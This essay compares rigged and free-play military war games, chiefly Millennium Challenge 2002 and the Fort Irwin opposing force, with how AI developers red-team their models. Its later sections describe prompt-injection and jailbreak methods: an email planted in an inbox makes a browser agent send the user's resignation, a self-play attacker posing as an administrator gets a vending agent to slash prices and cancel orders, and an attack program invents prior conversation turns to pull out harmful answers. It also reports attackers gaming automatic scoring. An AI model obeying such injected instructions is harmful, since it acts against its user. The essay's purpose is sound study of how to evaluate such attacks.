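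The command wanted to assess rapid decisive operations, a concept for defeating an enemy much faster than before. Two especially ambitious ideas supported it. "Effects-based operations" would combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure, choosing each action for its effect on the enemy as a whole. "Operational net assessment" would pool what the government knew about the enemy so that commanders could predict those effects.

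The fullest account from the enemy's side is Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he finished three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for it, and the National Security Archive (2024) then published the declassified parts. Van Riper describes the restrictions on Red one at a time and, after most of them, notes in brackets whether the restriction should have a minor, moderate or significant effect on an assessment of the concepts.

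Red had planned to slow the American build-up by laying mines and firing missiles from merchant ships, but the control cell let the build-up go ahead unopposed, so Blue's fleet was already in the Gulf when play began. Blue also had weapons that did not yet exist. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more of one type of missile interceptor than the Navy could have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He advised drawing "absolutely no conclusions" from the success of Blue's missile defence.

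Blue sent Red an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, without success. The US government had recently announced that it might strike first against emerging threats, and he concluded that Blue was about to do so. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he needed flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. He sent sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights instead of radio, to keep Blue from intercepting the messages.

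Early on 27 July a second group of American amphibious ships entered the Gulf, and Van Riper attacked. His forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. He told Zenko that it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

Blue had some warning. Twelve days earlier, an intelligence summary had noted that Red's flights over water were consistent with training for a simultaneous missile strike on a valuable American ship.

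### How many ships?

Sources differ on how many ships Red sank. Zenko counts 19, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Jones's Washington Post story, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, also gives 19. The introduction to *The Immutable Nature of War*, NOVA's December 2003 interview with Van Riper, gives 16, and OODA Loop's *Preparing to fail* describes the loss of an entire fleet of 16. An early U.S. Naval Institute article that relied on leaks mentions only an attack by boats that destroyed "all or much" of the amphibious force. The counts may differ partly because some ships stayed afloat but could no longer fight. Van Riper's report lists these separately from the ships destroyed.

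The control cell put the number at four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that the cell based its figures on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships had separately assessed the hits and found far more damage.

General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, gave reporters a different kind of explanation that September. He said that the real ships taking part had to stay in designated training lanes near the coast (Department of Defense transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The simulation moved Blue's virtual fleet to match, so ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon were suddenly within sight of the enemy. The ships' simulated defences had also started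 shooting at civilian traffic, so the staff had switched them off.

These serious flaws make the sinking poor evidence that a real fleet would have gone down in ten minutes. But when the staff discovered that Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, the retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated, and this saved only one cruiser. His correction did not address the fleet's position, which may have mattered more.

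The organisers therefore had two reasons to refloat the ships. The result was wrong, and the exercise could not continue without a fleet. The second reason would have applied even if the simulation had been perfect. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the second point in a remark quoted on a blog about the exercise, *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*. He asked whether, if he died on the first day, it was better to leave him idle for the next 13 days or to bring him back to life and get 13 more days of experiment out of him.

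Van Riper did not much mind the reset. He had played in many war games and expected one, according to OODA Loop, and his team prepared for another round. He objected mainly to what happened after the reset.

### From free play to script

The rules for fighting at night were already changing. Blue did not have enough staff to play around the clock, so the control cell had declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental". Red could not start a significant attack during those hours except in response to Blue. On the afternoon of 28 July the control cell issued new rules that barred Red's ships from moving and its submarines from attacking at night. At 3:40 the next morning it replaced them with rules that let both sides move their land forces but allowed only Blue to start a fight on land.

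Van Riper complained about three changes in three days. He thought they distracted his staff and sometimes favoured Blue, but rated their effect on the assessment as minimal.

He considered what began on 29 July much more serious. The exercise director started sending operational orders directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. StrategyPage adds that the head referee was this officer's boss outside the exercise, which would have made the orders hard to refuse. The director's reason was that Blue had not created the conditions for its planned landings, which real troops were about to carry out.

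Messages reproduced in the report show how the staff created those conditions. In one, the writer listed Red's remaining air-defence batteries and which of them should switch on their radars, making them easier to find and hit. They were to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes". If that failed, the staff would turn the surviving batteries off. The writer worried that switching on so many coastal missile launchers as well "may be overkill", but wanted a safe corridor for the landing.

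According to Zenko, some air defences survived even this, and the control cell then forbade Red to fire during the live parachute drop. It also protected the transport aircraft bringing in the other troops. StrategyPage reports that the umpires argued they could not test a landing if Blue could never make one, to which Van Riper replied that this was his point.

Red also had chemical weapons, and Van Riper proposed to use nerve agent if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused because this did not fit the character Van Riper was playing. Van Riper answered that the character description plainly allowed it. When his chief of staff asked again on 1 August, he was told that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan later gave reporters another reason. He said that real commanders facing lasting contamination would have waited or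 landed elsewhere, and that the exercise had neither the time nor the space for that.

By 5 August Blue was preparing to attack four disputed islands but found it could not assemble enough force to take them all. The control cell told Red to script the surrender of two, so Blue had only two left to attack. Van Riper saw three possible explanations for Blue's difficulty. Red might have been too strong from the start, Blue's new intelligence methods might have failed to show it where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation might have left Red with more troops than it should have had. The scripted surrender let the exercise continue without anyone having to find out which explanation was right.

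The same thing happened in the hunt for Van Riper's character. His staff put the general's location into the simulation on 1 August, and Blue's surveillance failed to find him. From 5 August the control cell scripted his location each day, until Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August as planned.

Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. He told NOVA that the exercise was not rigged at the start, when either side could have won, and that the scripting began on about the third or fourth day. In his report, written much closer to the events, he put the change slightly later. He treated 29 July as the day Blue stopped facing a thinking enemy, and described the result as preordained from 31 July at the latest.

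Van Riper was not a neutral witness. Zenko says that he distrusted the concepts beforehand and set out to expose their faults. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval matters, goes further and argues that the episode shows more about "an ego-tripping general" than about American forces. But the command came to agree with him on the central fact. It wrote in its final report, in a passage Zenko quotes, that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". The command also conceded that changing the rules had caused confusion and might have helped Blue.

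The opening summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 final report* gives no indication of this and describes the event as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

### The organisers' case

Before the exercise, Kernan told reporters that "this is free play" and that the opposing force could win. Afterwards he said he regretted using the term. He argued that any exercise has limits on time, troops and training areas, and that this one had more than most.

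The transport aircraft for the landings were available for only 36 hours. The United States was already fighting in Afghanistan, and many units had other duties to return to. The headquarters that had prepared for 18 months to lead Blue was sent to Afghanistan in June, so a replacement from Texas had less than two weeks to get ready. The simulation linked 42 separate models, and Kernan feared that a crash would leave him unable to control the event. He also had 11 main concepts to try, along with 27 initiatives for the services to test together and 46 that belonged to individual services.

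He could not easily have postponed the landings until Blue had earned them. If Red had kept its air defences and the troops had stayed at home, the services would have lost an expensive chance to practise together. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, Kernan's deputy, said that "certain things are scripted" in an event of this size because the organisers could never bring it all together otherwise.

Kernan also argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. Kernan said an exercise measures trained troops against established doctrine, while an experiment tests a hypothesis and may need more interference. He was partly right, since experimenters do control conditions, for example by holding the weather constant or giving Red a fixed number of missiles. But they have to leave the result open, and Van Riper complained that staff had designed many of the later encounters to produce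 the result they wanted.

The command learned a good deal from the unscripted part. Bell, the defending commander, said that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and called it a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson". He became a strong supporter of red teams and estimated that he set up at least 20 of them in later commands. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, could see both sides' plans and knew the attack was coming. He was struck that Blue's staff had not foreseen it, although he believed Bell had. Cash concluded that the intelligence tool meant to let Blue "see all, know all" had failed.

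The command acknowledged that some of its concepts were not ready. In the Department of Defense transcript, Kernan says that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. He still believed in effects-based operations but said they needed more work, and he thought the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist. This conflicts with Zenko's account, which says officials told the press that every major concept had been validated.

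### What a scripted event can prove

Van Riper's most general claim comes in his note on the hunt for the general. He found it "difficult to see how any scripted event could be used to assess" the concepts. A little probability theory supports him. Let W stand for a Blue victory. How strongly a victory supports the concept depends on the ratio

P(W | the concept works) / P(W | the concept does not work)

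The larger the ratio, the stronger the support. If the control cell will make sure that Blue wins whether or not the concept works, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the concept worked should still think so after the victory. The same reasoning applies to a single event, such as finding the enemy general.

One reply is that the landings tested more than one idea. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) reported before the exercise that it would test "the theories, equipment and doctrine" that American forces would use. The blog post on the command's view also accepts that organisers often need scripts to test equipment, although it finds some of their explanations unsatisfactory.

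A new communications system is a good example. On a flight from Virginia to California, the Blue commander used it to plan the landings with more than 400 other planners and commanders. Kernan said that he was out of contact for only about 15 minutes, while changing from the aircraft to a command ship. Red had orders not to shoot at the landing force, but nobody had scripted whether the system would work. Its success was therefore evidence that it could connect those people from a moving aircraft, though not that it would keep working if an enemy tried to jam it.

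Procedures can pass a similar test. Kernan admitted that the control cell had forced Blue to plan a hurried raid on a site with chemical or biological weapons, because the exercise would not otherwise have reached that point in time. He wanted to know whether the commander could quickly gather intelligence, decide and get orders to his units. Although the control cell had imposed the problem, Blue still had to solve it, and everyone would have seen if planning had taken too long.

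Even one of the major concepts could be tested this way. The "standing joint force headquarters" was a permanent team of 55 specialists who would join a commander's staff at the start of a crisis. When the replacement headquarters took over at short notice, the team went to Texas to help it prepare. Kernan said that they did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. He was promoting the idea, and there was no similar headquarters without the team for comparison. But the result did not depend on Red's freedom of action.

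Van Riper's claim is therefore too broad if it covers everything the command called a concept. It holds for rapid decisive operations, which were supposed to defeat an enemy who was trying to win. Each case depends on whether the script fixed what the organisers wanted to learn about. Van Riper allowed for some of this himself, writing that his team could not observe the technical and procedural initiatives, and that the exercise may have helped to develop procedures as training. He also told NOVA that a war game can be designed to teach players about a piece of equipment.

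A script can make failures more informative, although it makes successes less so. If Blue could not destroy every battery even after Red had switched on its radar, either Blue's methods or the simulation had a serious problem. A control cell that helps the defender should therefore take particular care to record where that help was not enough, whereas the one in Millennium Challenge tended to add more help.

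The danger is greatest when people forget which events the control cell helped along. Cash told reporters that Blue had used operational net assessment to identify key individuals in the enemy's network, and that removing them had weakened the enemy leader. He seems to have been describing raids in Van Riper's report. According to the report, the control cell's special operations staff directly supplied the information for the first raid and later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment database. The second raid relied on scripted intelligence to bring its targets together in one place. If these were the same operations, Cash was crediting the database with what the control cell had supplied.

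A claim about stealth aircraft is harder to judge. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air forces in the experiment, said that stealth fighters and bombers had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. By 29 July Blue had destroyed some types of battery without help from Red's radar orders, and Hobbins may have had those in mind. But anyone using his statement to justify buying aircraft would need to separate those batteries from the ones whose radars were switched on so that they could be hit.

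The U.S. Naval Institute article describes a more disastrous case. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers tested their plan in a war game and lost several aircraft carriers. Umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the planners, and the carriers sank in the real battle. Returning the ships to the game would have done little harm if the planners had first taken the losses seriously.

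### When the defender runs the control cell

Joint Forces Command had promoted the concepts and also employed the people who ruled on whether the concepts had worked. An AI developer that tests its own model can easily be in the same position. It has a strong interest in the model passing, and it acts as both defender and control cell if it also chooses the forbidden questions, the attacks and when testing stops.

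A developer can control an AI red-team test less visibly than the orders of 29 July controlled Red, because it doesn't have to overrule an enemy commander. Suppose the developer uses a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that it runs unchanged against every version of a model. When the model refuses, nobody switches to a different attack. If the developer leaves out a kind of attack that it knows will work, the effect is much like forbidding Red to use chemical weapons, but there is no Red commander to report the restriction, as Van Riper did.

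The stopping point can matter as much as the attacks. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A developer testing the same model will therefore usually report no successes if it stops after 10 attempts and at least one if it continues to 100. Stopping early may be reasonable, since testers cost money and products have release dates. Kernan had his 36 hours for similar reasons. But a developer that stops because of a deadline should limit its claims accordingly.

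AI developers can do something similar to refloating the fleet when they find an attack that works, train the model to refuse it, and run the same list of attacks again. The first run may have taught them a great deal, as the sinking taught Bell. But a better score on the second run mainly shows that the training worked on those attacks. To find out whether the model has become harder to attack in general, developers need someone who can study the retrained model and choose new attacks that have a real chance of succeeding.

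Fixed lists are still useful, for much the same reason the scripted landings were. They can show whether a filter is switched on, or whether an update has broken a refusal that used to work. A failure on a familiar list is especially worrying because the developer could have prepared for it.

Developers could report their own test results in the format of Van Riper's report, listing each restriction on the attackers, the reason for it, and how much it weakens the conclusion. If the testers had no time to try an attack, the effect might be "minor" for a recipe assistant but "significant" if the developer wants to claim that its model can resist attacks by a government.

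## The professional opposing force that usually wins

The US Army's permanent opposing forces exist to train other units, but they practise far more than those units can and usually beat them. Many times a year, this creates the same difficulty that the organisers of Millennium Challenge faced once, when the opposing force was inconveniently good.

### A resident enemy

The National Training Center grew out of worries that followed the Vietnam War. According to a U.S. Army history, the Warsaw Pact's tank forces were growing, and in 1973 Arab armies with similar tactics and equipment had at first done well against Israel. Weapons also had longer ranges and units moved faster, which made it hard to train a whole brigade near its barracks. The Army considered a dozen sites in the United States and Canada, and in August 1979 it chose Fort Irwin, 642,000 acres (about 2,600 square kilometres) of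 Californian desert.

The centre began training units in the early 1980s. Army brigades come for rotations of about two weeks and fight a resident opposing force that spends more than 200 days a year in the field. Lasers on the weapons and sensors on the soldiers and vehicles register hits, so umpires no longer have to estimate casualties.

The U.S. Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), the regulation that governs this centre and its sister centres, assigns the role of control cell to an operations group. The group writes the scenario, plays the visitors' higher headquarters and supplies the observers, who also coach. Most platoons have one observer and each company has three. Others follow the battalion and brigade staffs day and night.

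After a fight, the observers hold an after-action review. The Army wants soldiers and their leaders to discover for themselves what happened, why it happened, and how to keep their strengths and overcome their weaknesses, rather than just hear a list of mistakes. Observers also hold short reviews with small groups while the exercise continues, and the unit's own leaders get to run at least one review per rotation. Having to practise a task again "is not an indication of failure". The Army also wants the consequences of decisions to "fully develop", because the review can't show what caused a defeat if the control cell stepped in to prevent it.

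### Why the regiment wins

By the late 1990s the resident force was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment. It seldom lost, even though it had the oldest fighting equipment in the active Army, based on technology from the 1960s and 1970s, and about 40% of its people left every year, as in other units. Its commander at the time, Colonel Rosenberger, had spent 12 years fighting against the regiment and watching it, and he tried to explain its success in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*.

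Rosenberger starts with organisation. The regiment's tank crews, infantry, engineers and other specialists live, train and fight together all the time. A visiting brigade was a temporary collection of units, often from different divisions or bases, that had rarely trained together. He compares the contest to a neighbourhood pick-up team playing the Denver Broncos.

The regiment also repeats a small number of basic drills until everyone meets the standard. It has to do this often, because people forget complicated tasks and because about 1,000 new soldiers arrive each year. (His figures imply a regiment of roughly 2,500.)

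Finally, nobody can fight or lead in the regiment without passing written and oral exams, terrain walks, an apprenticeship and practical tests. Even the regimental commander has to demonstrate his skills. Rosenberger thinks this certification may be the most important difference, since the Army did not require the commanders and staff officers of visiting brigades to prove their competence before taking up their posts.

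Readers who commented on a later reprint of the essay gave more weight to the regiment's advantages as host. It usually defends, and it knows the ground, how visitors usually attack, and the narrow objectives they have to reach. One reader added that its soldiers can go home to shower and sleep, which made it "almost an unfair comparison".

Rosenberger denies that the regiment wins simply because it fights more often or knows the terrain, but his own account gives both explanations considerable support. He calls terrain walks, in which soldiers learn to read and use the landscape, the most influential tool in the regiment's training. Presumably the regiment takes many of these walks on or near the land where it will fight. He also considers frequent practice essential, and blames the visitors' poor results partly on their lack of money and time for it.

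One of the readers says that the Army later reorganised its brigades as permanent combined-arms teams, much as Rosenberger wanted, and that the opposing force still regularly defeats them. The reader gives no count of battles, but if the reader is right, organisation was probably not the main reason for the regiment's success.

An experiment from before the centre opened also suggests that an opposing force can become good quickly. Warnick and Smith (1981), in *Battlefield Realism*, studied a test of anti-tank vehicles in which a mixed group of Marines and soldiers played a Soviet force. Their leader was a first lieutenant with less than three years' service, and they had trained intensively for only a few weeks. They frequently beat a Marine unit that its own officers had judged well trained, although they outnumbered it.

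The defending Marines improved too. They needed four or five repetitions to gain enough composure to handle the assault, and by the end the test director believed they could defeat any force of similar size in the world. Some of this improvement must have been specific to the test, because both sides repeated the same three scenarios.

Repetition therefore seems to explain more than organisation does, but it is hard to separate from the home advantage. A soldier who fights many battles at Fort Irwin gets better both at fighting in general and at fighting there. One of Rosenberger's readers suggests sending the regiment to the Army's training centre in Louisiana to see how it compares with visiting brigades there. If it still won on unfamiliar ground, against a resident force with the home advantage, Rosenberger's explanation would look much stronger.

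The opposing force's knowledge of the ground gives it an unfair advantage, but this may not matter much for training, since an enemy defending its own country would have the same advantage. It matters more when people treat a brigade's defeat as evidence that the brigade is bad.

### An equal chance to win

The Army's 2018 regulation requires each centre to provide a "freethinking, capabilities-based" opposing force "with an equal chance to win". Scenarios should be those "where the outcome is not assured". The same chapter also requires the opposing force to have capabilities "that can be adjusted to satisfy" the visitors' training objectives and "training outcomes". The 2018 edition replaced one from 2013 and still seems to be in force. GlobalSpec's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), an undated entry in a catalogue of technical standards, lists it as the most current.

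These requirements are compatible if the centre adjusts the enemy's resources before the fight and then lets both sides make their own decisions. A strong chess player can start without a rook and still try to win. If a brigade needs to practise defending itself against helicopters, the centre can give the opposing force more helicopters and let its commander decide how to use them. Taking equipment away from a regiment that nearly always wins would also make the fight more equal.

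The Army can't mean "equal" literally, because the regulation also calls for the "toughest, most challenging fight short of war" and an opposing force that remains the best trained in the world. Such a force would win far more than half its battles against ordinary brigades. The Army more plausibly means that nobody should guarantee the visiting brigades a victory.

A real conflict arises if the opposing force's commander sensibly keeps his helicopters on the ground, because the brigade then gets no practice against them. Under the regulation, the centre's commander is to use "the minimal control necessary" to make sure that the unit exercises its training objectives, which seems to let him order the helicopters to fly. The brigade might still fail to shoot them down, so that order would leave the result open, whereas an order to fly slowly past the brigade's guns would decide it. The orders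 in Millennium Challenge that made Red's batteries switch on their radars were much closer to the second order.

The phrase "training outcomes" is the weakest part of the wording because it is ambiguous. It can mean a skill that the brigade should have by the end of its visit, which the Army can adjust the enemy to teach. But a visiting commander could take it to mean a successful attack, which would contradict the requirement that the outcome should not be assured.

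### Holding the enemy back

In *The Three Man Team*, a Combat Studies Group blog post, a former soldier describes an exercise in which he and 11 others played insurgents and evaded a battalion for ten days. They left many of their messages on paper at agreed hiding places because they believed the battalion was trying to intercept their radio traffic. Then some of them drove a stolen vehicle into the battalion's base and "shot" the staff, and their superiors reprimanded them.

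An anonymous reader defended the reprimand. Because the insurgents didn't use radios, the reader argued, the battalion's listeners had nothing to intercept and its intelligence officer had little to analyse, so its commanders wasted much of the exercise guessing. An anonymous comment on an unverified story is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on the story. Interception is a specialised job, and people cannot improve at it if the enemy never transmits. Van Riper's couriers and signal lights must also have deprived Blue's listeners of some practice.

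Warnick and Smith give firmer support for holding back some of the enemy's abilities at first. Commanders from both sides of the Marine test recommended training in phases, each adding a new difficulty, such as greater speed, jamming, smoke or artillery, so that soldiers could get used to one before facing the next.

The argument against holding back is that an easy enemy gives the defender false confidence. In the Marine test, the director found that actions that had seemed good enough in earlier exercises were inadequate against a well-trained enemy. Soldiers who thought they had hidden their vehicles well were surprised to be hit. An easier enemy would probably have confirmed their officers' good opinion of them. Warnick and Smith concluded that "less would have been learned" if the opposing force had held back.

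They therefore warned the managers of the new training centre to resist pressure to "water down" the enemy so that visiting units could make a good showing. They expected this pressure because commanders feared that a bad result could damage their careers. They also advised the centre to play down any grading. Losing does not seem to have discouraged many of the defenders they surveyed. Of 77 people, 70 said that regular manoeuvres against such an enemy would improve their skills, and 63 said it would make them more interested in training. The survey recorded these opinions but did not measure skill.

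Even the radio silence in the blogger's exercise may have taught the battalion something. One soldier worked out where he would put a lookout if he were the enemy, searched that spot and saw sunlight reflecting off the insurgents' binoculars. Real insurgents who expect the Americans to be listening also have good reason to stay off the radio.

A sensible compromise would be to order the opposing force to use its radios early in a rotation, tell the visiting unit about the order in the after-action review, and let the opposing force go silent later. The argument for holding back is strongest when soldiers are first learning a skill and weakest in their last training battle before war, because the next enemy will not hold back.

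### An attacker for one browser

A permanent AI red team that tests one company's models for years also learns where those models tend to fail. An attack program can make far more practice attacks on a model than people can.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a program. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, which makes the agent a target for prompt injection. OpenAI built an attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour so that the model does it more often.

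Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a record of how the browser agent would reason and act. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft and can repeat the process several times. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage that a criminal would lack.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports. Some attacks steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

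The company used these findings to train a more resistant version of the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it. It also plans to feed techniques it observes in real attacks into the same process, which would help keep its own attacker similar to real ones.

The December account gave no success rates for the attacker, before or after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. The account is therefore good evidence that the attacker could find new weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about how well the repairs worked. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

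### GPT-Red

OpenAI published far more about the successor. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. The company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models.

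Each round of training begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching documents or writing software. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and one place where it can write, such as the body of an email. It tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward. The defender then encounters the attack while working on its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it gains little by refusing to do anything.

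Wallace and colleagues found that the choice of defender strongly affects what an attacker learns. An attacker trained against a defender that did not learn became better mainly at beating that defender and worse at beating others. When both sides learned but there was only one defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different strengths produced more varied attacks. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the other eight, because the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses.

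The regiment at Fort Irwin faces a new visiting brigade each month, so it cannot rely on the mistakes of one commander. But the brigades share a doctrine and usually attack in familiar ways, so they may offer less variety than one would expect from so many opponents.

GPT-Red was a very strong attacker by the end of its training. In a recreation of a public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). It also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It then got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

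Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it has not explored. It also had less training in jailbreaks and in attacks that use images or run over several turns of conversation. The gap in multi-turn attacks is important because misuse reports and earlier research suggest that attackers often work this way.

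### GPT-Red's home advantage

GPT-Red has many of the advantages that critics attribute to the regiment. It usually sees the user's latest message, which tells it what the defender is trying to do. It can practise on the defender before the real attack, and it sometimes sees a full record of the defender's response. It tested many messages on a close copy of the vending machine agent before attacking the real one. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger would normally have to guess what the stranger will ask an assistant to do, yet Wallace and colleagues describe their threat model as realistic.

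Attackers can also become experts in the exercise itself. In one test, the defender had orders never to output certain symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic scoring counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such tricks common. Using them is like a resident force using its knowledge of the quirks of its own training ground, and it reveals very little about how the defender would cope with a real enemy.

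In AI, researchers can separate some of these advantages. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers in the contest when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red, which also had special training, did better still. So both practice against the particular opponent and general training in attack helped. The Army would need something like the proposed trip to Louisiana to learn as much about its regiment.

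The regiment keeps winning partly because each brigade takes its lessons home and a new one replaces it. GPT-Red, by contrast, lost most of its lead once OpenAI had used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes directly to the model and tries to override its developer's instructions. In the recreated contest, where the attacker's instructions were hidden in other material, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%.

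Such results could give a developer the same false confidence as an exercise against a weak enemy, because GPT-5.6 had trained on this attacker's methods. It did worse on attacks, tasks and fields of work that OpenAI had kept out of its training, some of them chosen for their difficulty. It resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks, although some of the failures may be marking errors. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the original contest. This is encouraging, but those attacks were a static attack set that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6.

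GPT-Red had at least passed something like the regiment's certification, since it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its failures against GPT-5.6 are therefore more informative than those of an attacker that had never broken a model.

### Copying an attacker

The comparison with the regiment fails because software is easy to copy. GPT-Red was expensive to train, but OpenAI can run many copies at once and keep old versions indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues matched attackers from various stages of training against defenders from various stages, and found that later attackers were almost always better against every defender. An army cannot bring back its opposing force from 1999 to fight a brigade today. The regiment also has to train about 1,000 new people a year just to maintain its skill. Warnick and Smith found that even a few weeks of repeating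 the same scenarios bored some of the people who played the enemy.

Individual attacks can also be reused, though they become less effective as models improve. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a collection of GPT-Red's attacks on models it had not trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the older models as on the newer ones.

Because AI models are easily copied, an attacker who is an expert in a single defender is also more realistic than in a war. A brigade's weaknesses depend largely on its people and change as they leave, whereas everyone who uses the same version of a model has the same defender. A criminal can buy access to that model, practise on it, and use a successful attack against many of its users, so an attack that works on only one popular model may be very valuable. Repairs spread just as widely. OpenAI, for example, sent its retrained browser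 agent to all Atlas users.

Rare failures also matter more when attacks are easy to repeat. An opposing force with a 0.05% chance of winning a battle would pose no threat to a brigade, because it could never fight enough battles. An attack program as good as GPT-Red could send 2,000 messages, of which about one would succeed on average.

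## The rules that bind AI red teams

An attack program can send 2,000 messages only if the rules of the test allow it. Some rules follow from the threat model. For example, if customers cannot look inside a model, testers who imitate customers should not look inside it either. Other rules exist because a test has to end, fit a budget, or produce a score that researchers can compare with others.

### Two sets of rules

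*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker and states its rules unusually clearly. The program invents a conversation in which the target model seems to have been helping already, and ends it with a forbidden request. A second language model, the judge, scores the reply for harm from 0 to 5. The program then uses earlier conversations and their scores as examples when it writes the next one. The requests come from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviours. The team selected a representative 50 from 278 of these, because running all 278 would have taken several days of computing for each version of the attack.

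In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They worked on nine set tasks, such as drawing out gender bias or getting the model to reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations, or about 28 per student, which is roughly one every four minutes.

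| Rule | Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Four models with public weights, then five commercial ones | One small model | Weaknesses in other models and in the software around them |
| Access | The model's replies only | The model's replies only | Attacks that use the model's internal calculations |
| Time | No separate limit | Two hours per person | Attacks that take days to develop |
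| Attempts | 100 per request | As many as fit into two hours | Rare successes |
| Goals | 50 requests from a public list | Nine tasks | Harms that nobody put on the list |
| Conversation | One submission containing an invented conversation | Real conversations with about three attacking messages each | Slow persuasion over many turns |
| Real people and systems | None | None | What a model would do with real accounts, tools or victims |

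The limit on attempts strongly affected the results of the automated attack. Its most resistant main target was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The program obtained a nearly complete harmful answer to 40% of the requests after 10 attempts per request, 74% after 50, and 90% after 100. Over the second fifty attempts, the share of requests with a fully detailed answer rose from 46% to 72%, and it might have kept rising. This seems to contradict Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' conclusion that attempts beyond the fiftieth bring little benefit.

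Many tests allow the attacker only one message. In a comparison across the four main targets, the bare request got a fully detailed answer 9% of the time on average. The rate rose to 29% when the program packed its invented conversation into one long message, and to 90% when it presented the same material as separate turns. Even this program does not hold a real conversation, because it writes both sides and cannot react to the model's actual replies.

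For the commercial models, the team added another rule: the program had to replay, word for word, the 40 most harmful attacks it had developed against gpt-oss-120B. These worked 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues interpret this as a sharp difference in robustness between companies. It may be one, but the attack set was static, so the low figures for Claude measure how well it resisted attacks developed against another company's model. The program would probably have done better if it had been allowed 100 attempts at Claude itself.

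Two hours suited the students' exercise because Giarrusso and colleagues mainly wanted examples of many techniques to classify. Two hours of testing would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Static and adaptive attacks

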